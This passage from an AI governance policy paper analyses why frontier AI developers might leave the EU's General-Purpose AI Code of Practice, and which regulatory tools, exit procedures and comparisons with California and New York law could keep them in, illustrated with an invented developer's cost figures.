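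A frontier developer depends on investors, chips and electricity, and European authorities are not the main source of any of them. The US government has more leverage, as when its export order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026. The EU can grant or deny access to its customers, which matters a great deal to a developer with large European sales but would not make it ask for stricter supervision in a crisis.

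Developers can also move more easily than banks, but moving does less to free them from regulation. OpenAI can serve a customer in Madrid from a data centre in Texas, whereas a bank usually needs a local licence and often local capital. Mistral could threaten to move from Paris to New York, and France would have reason to worry about the jobs, but after moving the company would still have to comply with the AI Act for every model it sold in Europe.

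## Designing a regime that the most capable developers stay in

AI developers lack most of the ties that keep banks and brokers in their regimes, so a government that wants developers to stay in a code has to change what they gain by leaving. A developer gains by leaving when C, the cost that leaving saves, exceeds A + E + R, so the government can lower C or raise A, E or R.

| Tool | Term it changes | What it needs |
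|---|---|---|
| General validity for the Code | C falls | New legislation |
| Common rules | C falls | A finding that the Code is inadequate, then an implementing act |
| Licensing | C falls | New legislation |
| Lighter reporting for signatories | C falls | An update of the Code |
| Protection from lawsuits | E rises, if it includes damages | New legislation |
| Public purchasing | R rises | Conditions in each tender |
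| Recognition by other governments | C falls or R rises | Agreements between authorities |
| Signing by chapter, the Signatory Taskforce, regular review | C falls | Nothing new |

None of these tools raises A, the cost of proving compliance another way. The AI Office could raise it by sending non-signatories more questions than it needs answered, but that would burden small newcomers far more than Meta. It would also be hard to defend in court, because EU authorities must act proportionately.

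### Making the rules stricter outside the Code

A rule that binds everyone lowers C, because a developer saves nothing by leaving if it has to follow the same measure anyway. The most direct way to bind everyone was Article 56(6), which, as adopted in 2024, let the Commission approve a code by an implementing act (a legal act that fills in the details of a law) and give it general validity in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted this power, with effect from 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission can therefore no longer use Article 56(6) to extend the Code to a developer that leaves.

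The legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't give companies a presumption of conformity, so a formal act of approval wasn't strictly necessary. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result.

The case for restoring general validity is that it would end most of the problems exits cause. The Act never specified what general validity would have meant for companies that hadn't signed, but if it had made the Code binding on them, C would have fallen almost to zero, and one exit could not have set off others. The case against is that the Code was drafted as a voluntary text. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) objected that the drafters worked with some 1,000 stakeholders and no structured rules, whereas an EU regulation governs how harmonised standards are made. That objection would be stronger if the Code bound companies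 that had refused it. Companies would also fight harder over the wording of a text that could later become compulsory.

#### Common rules

The Commission has kept a related power under Article 56(9). It can adopt common rules on how to meet Articles 53 and 55, again by an implementing act, which needs the support of a committee of member states. According to the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, it can do this if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The other condition was that no code could be finished by 2 August 2025, but one was.

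The Commission and the AI Board have declared the Code adequate, so the Commission would have to reverse a published judgement to find it inadequate. It might have grounds to do so if several leading developers left. Article 56(6) requires it to evaluate both whether a code covers the duties and whether it achieves its objectives, and a code that hardly any frontier developer follows achieves little. The companies would answer that adequacy depends on the text, not on who has signed it. No court has decided the question.

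If the Commission declared the Code inadequate in order to bind the developers that had left, it would also hurt the remaining signatories, which would lose the text they had relied on to show compliance. The Commission could reduce this harm by copying the Code's measures into the common rules and announcing a transition period. The power is probably more useful as a warning, because a developer has less to gain from leaving if it expects many exits to lead to common rules.

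#### Licensing

Under a licensing law, a developer would need permission before putting a systemic-risk model on the market, instead of being able to sell it until the Commission finds a problem. The authority could make outside evaluation or a security standard a condition of the licence, and those measures would drop out of C.

EU legislators could pass such a law on the same legal basis as the AI Act. They can move quickly when they agree. They adopted the Digital Omnibus less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, although it mostly relaxed or postponed duties, which is easier to agree on than introducing a new permit.

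The larger problem would be delay. GovAI counted 375 releases by four developers in eight years, or about 47 a year. If a third of them needed a licence, the AI Office would receive about 16 applications a year from those four companies alone. With its present staff, it could thoroughly evaluate about a dozen models a year. Either a queue would form or the Office would approve models on the basis of documents alone. Licensing a model without testing it would falsely reassure the public and give the developer a useful defence after an accident.

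### Making membership worth more

#### Lighter reporting

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) already relaxes some requirements for signatories. They can submit a model report up to 15 business days after launch if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report at once. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month. Small and medium-sized companies can also comply in simpler ways.

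The Office could also accept one document for several purposes, such as a safety framework that a developer has already written for California. The public would lose little as long as the Office still received the same information. Requiring less information would be a poor way to keep a developer in the regime, because the reports are the main thing the Office would lose if the developer left.

Candour is a harder problem, because a signatory's own reports can make it easier to fine. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the Commission can still use the report as evidence. It could promise lower fines for faults that a signatory reports before anyone else finds them, as competition authorities do for members of cartels. But Article 55 already requires incident reports, so the Commission would be rewarding companies for obeying the law. Limiting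 the discount to near misses and other facts that the Act doesn't require companies to report would largely solve this.

#### Protection from lawsuits

As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have offered certified AI developers a different reward, a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to verify developers' safety measures and issue the certifications.

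The protection that certification gives a developer in court can be worth more than anything the AI Office can offer. Suppose a developer expects a 0.5% yearly chance of having to pay €2 billion in damages, or an expected cost of €10 million a year. If certification halves the chance of losing in court, it is worth €5 million a year, which the developer gives up when it leaves the regime.

People injured by a certified model would bear the cost of the bargain. They might get no compensation, even though they had no say in it and the developer could afford to pay. The verifiers would also compete for customers, as the bodies that monitor data protection codes could, and a developer might choose the most lenient one. A narrower version would keep full compensation for victims and protect a certified developer only from punitive damages, which American courts can award on top of compensation.

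The EU has less room to offer a liability shield. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and doesn't let companies or member states exclude the liability it creates. The Commission therefore can't offer signatories a shield itself, and the EU's legislators would have to amend the directive. Independent verification is possible without a shield. In November 2026 three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter pointing out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups asked the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Public verifiers would not depend on developers as customers.

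#### Public purchasing

Public bodies can raise R without a new law. In their tenders, they can award points to models that outside experts have evaluated, provided that the condition relates to what they are buying and that they accept equivalent proof. A developer that left the Code but kept its outside evaluators would rightly keep the points, because the public benefits from the evaluation rather than from the developer's signature.

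This tool is easy to start but slow to take effect, because thousands of authorities write their own tenders. It could also raise prices. If European public bodies spent €2 billion a year on such models and paid 1% more because fewer bidders scored well, taxpayers would pay an extra €20 million a year. That might be reasonable if it kept several developers in the Code, but not if only one developer's participation was in doubt. The AI Office could publish a template clause and let the larger buyers try it first.

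#### Recognition by other governments

Recognition works in two ways. If another government accepts the Code as proof of compliance with its own rules, a signatory avoids work there that it would have to do if it left, so R rises. If the other government imposes the same measure itself, a signatory can't avoid the cost of that measure by leaving the Code, so C falls. The second way is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill towards the EU.

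Both need governments to want much the same thing. Brussels is again seeking a worldwide agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk cites. The open letter calls on Brussels to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Recognition could also weaken the Code, since a developer would prefer the authority that required the least. The AI Office could avoid this by recognising particular tests whose methods it has examined, instead of whole foreign regimes.

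### Making it cheaper to stay

Signing by chapter lets a developer keep most of its commitments when it objects to a few. xAI might have signed nothing if it had had to accept the copyright rules. Companies can also join the EU's separate code on AI-generated content one section at a time, and the European Commission gives Meta as an example of a company that joined the first section.

A developer might drop the most important chapter, Safety and Security. To prevent this, the Commission could list a provider of systemic-risk models as a signatory only if it has signed that chapter, while leaving the other two optional. It could do this by changing its web page. Allowing opt-outs from individual measures would probably go too far, since signatories to the disinformation code used them to drop almost a third of their commitments.

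The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, reduces members' uncertainty about how the Code will be applied. The European Commission says the group exists to make that application coherent. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered how developers should monitor models after release and how their data-collecting programs should treat copyright reservations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. A member learns how the Office interprets a measure before it has to defend its own interpretation. It may also influence the Office's interpretation, an opportunity that is valuable to Google or OpenAI and that Meta gives up by staying out.

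That influence is also the argument against the group, because the companies the Office supervises meet with it regularly while rightsholders and independent researchers aren't members. The meetings could also help signatories coordinate objections to a measure. Publishing the minutes and the Office's answers would reduce both problems and help non-signatories write better gap analyses.

Regular review lets the AI Office repair measures whose burden outweighs their benefit. On the European Commission's timetable, the first review should come by about July 2027. Signatories have to sign each updated text afresh, so a safer design would keep a signatory bound by the old version until it signs the new one or formally withdraws. The Office can also avoid some rounds of signing by issuing guidance, because signatories are to interpret the Safety and Security chapter in line with the Office's guidance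 on the Act. Using guidance to add new demands, though, would create the legal uncertainty that Meta complained about.

### A developer for which leaving pays

An example shows how much these tools might achieve. Norvane, the fictional developer, is now a signatory with a turnover of €20 billion. All the figures are invented, though A, E and R are close to the earlier estimates.

The Code costs Norvane €14 million a year in evaluators, staff and reports beyond what the Act requires. It also delays two major releases a year by eight days each. Each day of delay costs €1 million in profit, or €16 million a year, so the total annual cost of the Code, C, is €30 million. If Norvane left, it would spend €4 million on proving compliance another way, face €11 million in extra expected penalties and lose €5 million in reputation and business. These costs total €20 million, so Norvane would gain €10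 million a year by leaving.

The first tool is shared testing, in which the AI Office accepts tests that outside experts have already done for the American or British authorities, provided it has examined their methods. This cuts the wait for each release from eight days to five. Norvane saves 2 × 3 × €1 million = €6 million a year, and C falls to €24 million.

The second tool is public purchasing. Norvane sells €400 million a year to public bodies in the EU and keeps 40% of it as profit. If it left the regime, it would lose 1% of those sales without this tool, but 5% if tenders gave points for outside evaluation, which Norvane would drop on leaving. The extra lost profit is 0.04 × €400 million × 0.4 = €6.4 million, which raises R to €11.4 million.

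| Millions of euros a year | C | A | E | R | Gain from leaving | Norvane's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 30 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 10 | Leaves |
| Shared testing | 24 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 4 | Leaves |
| Public purchasing | 30 | 4 | 11 | 11.4 | 3.6 | Leaves |
| Both | 24 | 4 | 11 | 11.4 | −2.4 | Stays |

Either tool would look like a failure if the official tried it without the other, and evaluators who tested them one at a time might recommend dropping both. Even with both in place, the margin is thin. If a day's delay cost Norvane €2 million instead of €1 million, C would start at €46 million, shared testing would bring it down to €34 million, and Norvane would gain €7.6 million by leaving despite both tools.

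A legal duty would keep Norvane in the Code even then. If the law required the same outside evaluation before release, Norvane would face the delay whether or not it stayed. C would fall to €14 million at most, less than the €20 million Norvane would lose by leaving with no other tool in place. Rewards for membership can keep a developer in when the Code costs it a little more than it gains, but a measure that delays important releases probably belongs in the law if the public needs it.

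### An exit procedure

Some developers will leave no matter what the regime offers them, so the regime also needs rules for leaving. The procedure below could be part of the next version of the Code.

1. **Notice.** The developer informs the AI Office in writing 90 days before it leaves and names the chapters it is leaving. The Office publishes the notice within five business days.
2. **Reasons.** The developer publishes a statement that identifies the measures it objects to. It may leave out trade secrets.
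3. **Handover.** At least 30 days before it leaves, the developer files its gap analysis and an up-to-date report on each systemic-risk model it still offers.
4. **Released models.** The developer keeps the Code's safeguards on models it released as a signatory until the Office has assessed its substitutes, but for no longer than 12 months.
5. **Incidents.** The Code's reporting deadlines continue to apply to those models for as long as the developer offers them. It also completes its reports on incidents that are still open.
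6. **Records.** The developer keeps its records for as long as it would have had to as a signatory.
7. **Return.** The developer may sign again at any time once its reports are up to date.

The notice period is meant to prevent a gap like the one after Twitter's exit, when the company had left one regime and the next did not yet apply. The 12-month limit in the fourth step protects the developer if the Office keeps delaying its assessment. The Office also starts with some knowledge of the developer's plans, because each model report describes how the developer intends to develop the model over the following six months.

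The current regime contains parts of this.

| Part | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Signatories may withdraw at any time | A notice period |
| Reasons | The Commission doesn't mention any duty to give them | A public statement |
| Handover | The Act requires alternative adequate means | A date for filing the proof |
| Released models | The Act's duties continue | A rule on the Code's own safeguards |
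| Incidents | The Act requires reports "without undue delay" | Fixed deadlines outside the Code |
| Records | The Code and the Act set periods of five and ten years | A rule that the Code's periods outlast the signature |
| Return | Companies may sign at any time | A requirement to bring reports up to date |

Records are most at risk when a developer withdraws. Signatories must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years and a detailed description of their evaluations and safeguards for ten years after a model's release. Neither measure mentions withdrawal, so a developer could argue that these commitments ended when it withdrew. The Act partly fills this gap by requiring the European representative of a developer based outside the EU to keep the model's technical documentation for ten years. A representative that believes the developer is breaching the Act must also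 resign and tell the AI Office why, which could serve as an early warning.

The Digital Omnibus gave the Office stronger powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, but not over the models themselves. The new Article 75a lets the Office order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance, and Article 75b lets it make a company's offers binding. If a developer that runs its own chatbot announced its exit, the Office could order it to preserve the chatbot's records that day, but would have to request documents about the underlying model one set at a time. A small amendment extending Article 75a to models would have a large effect on exits.

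A departing developer could also ignore the whole procedure, because the Commission can fine it for breaching the Act but not for breaking a promise in the Code. The Office could back up most of the steps with powers it already has. On the day of the notice, it could formally request the gap analysis and incident records, and fine the developer if it didn't answer. Only the public statement and the continued safeguards would depend on the developer keeping its promise.

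Exit rules may also make companies hesitate to sign, because they make the regime harder to leave. For Norvane, 90 days of notice would be a one-time cost of about a quarter of C, or €7.5 million. If it expects to remain a signatory for at least five years, that averages no more than €1.5 million a year. A more serious worry is that a costly formal exit makes a quiet one more attractive. Publishing which signatories file their reports on time would make it less so.

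### Laws with no code to leave

California and New York have avoided the problem of developers leaving a code by writing duties directly into law. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

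| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the safety measures | The developer | The developer | The Code's drafters, or the developer if it can justify its choice |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for signatories |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

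A developer can't leave either law while it does business in the state, but it can achieve much the same result by rewriting its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Norvane could therefore announce that it was ending outside evaluations and face no fine, but it would break the law if it ended them while its framework still promised them. The fines are also tiny for a large company. For one with $50 billion in annual sales, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of sales.

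The EU could let non-signatories choose their own rules, as California does, but assess those rules before they become binding. A non-signatory that files a gap analysis describes its own measures, and the AI Office could press it to offer them as binding commitments in a structured dialogue. The Commission could then enforce them with much larger fines than California's.

Because state law in California also requires a published framework, a developer that leaves the EU Code saves little by dropping that commitment. Anthropic's draft federal bill could undo this. *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web reported that it would override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. In the leaked version, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court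 that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. If Congress replaced the state duties with lighter federal ones, C would rise for every American signatory of the EU Code, even if nothing changed in Europe.

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter. If the G20 countries turned such principles into similar national duties, a developer would gain little by leaving any one regime. Principles alone would not change C, and any agreement would have to include both the United States and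 China to cover most frontier developers.

### Whether keeping everyone in lowers the standard

The main objection to all these tools is that a regime designed to keep every developer will require very little. The SEC's supervision of investment banks gives this objection some support, since officials saw the dangers at Bear Stearns and didn't demand changes. Companies would also learn that a credible threat to leave gets them a concession. The usual reply is that a strict code does little good if the developers with the most dangerous models are outside it.

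Both arguments depend on how much the law requires of developers who leave. Suppose the AI Act alone cuts a developer's risk by 20%, a lenient code cuts it by 30% and a strict code cuts it by 50%. Every developer would sign the lenient code, but the leading developer would refuse the strict one and comply only with the Act.

| Leader's share of the total risk | Cut in total risk, strict code without the leader | Cut in total risk, lenient code with everyone |
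|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 30% |
| 67% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 26% | 30% |

The strict code is better unless the leader accounts for more than two thirds of the risk. Without the Act, the strict code would achieve only 25% in the first row, and the lenient code would be better there too. So the reply is strong for voluntary pledges and much weaker in the EU, where a developer that leaves still has legal duties. It becomes somewhat stronger if the AI Office can't enforce those duties, or if the leader's exit leads others to leave.

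An official can usually drop a single measure instead of choosing between two whole codes. Suppose one measure in the strict code costs the leader €12 million a year and contributes one percentage point of the 50% cut in risk, while another costs €2 million and contributes five. If the leader would gain €10 million a year by leaving, dropping the first measure is enough to keep it in the regime. The risk from every developer then falls by 49%, whereas the overall cut would be 35% if the leader accounted for half the risk and left. The official should be ready to show the figures for the dropped measure, because the next developer to seek a concession may ask to drop the second.
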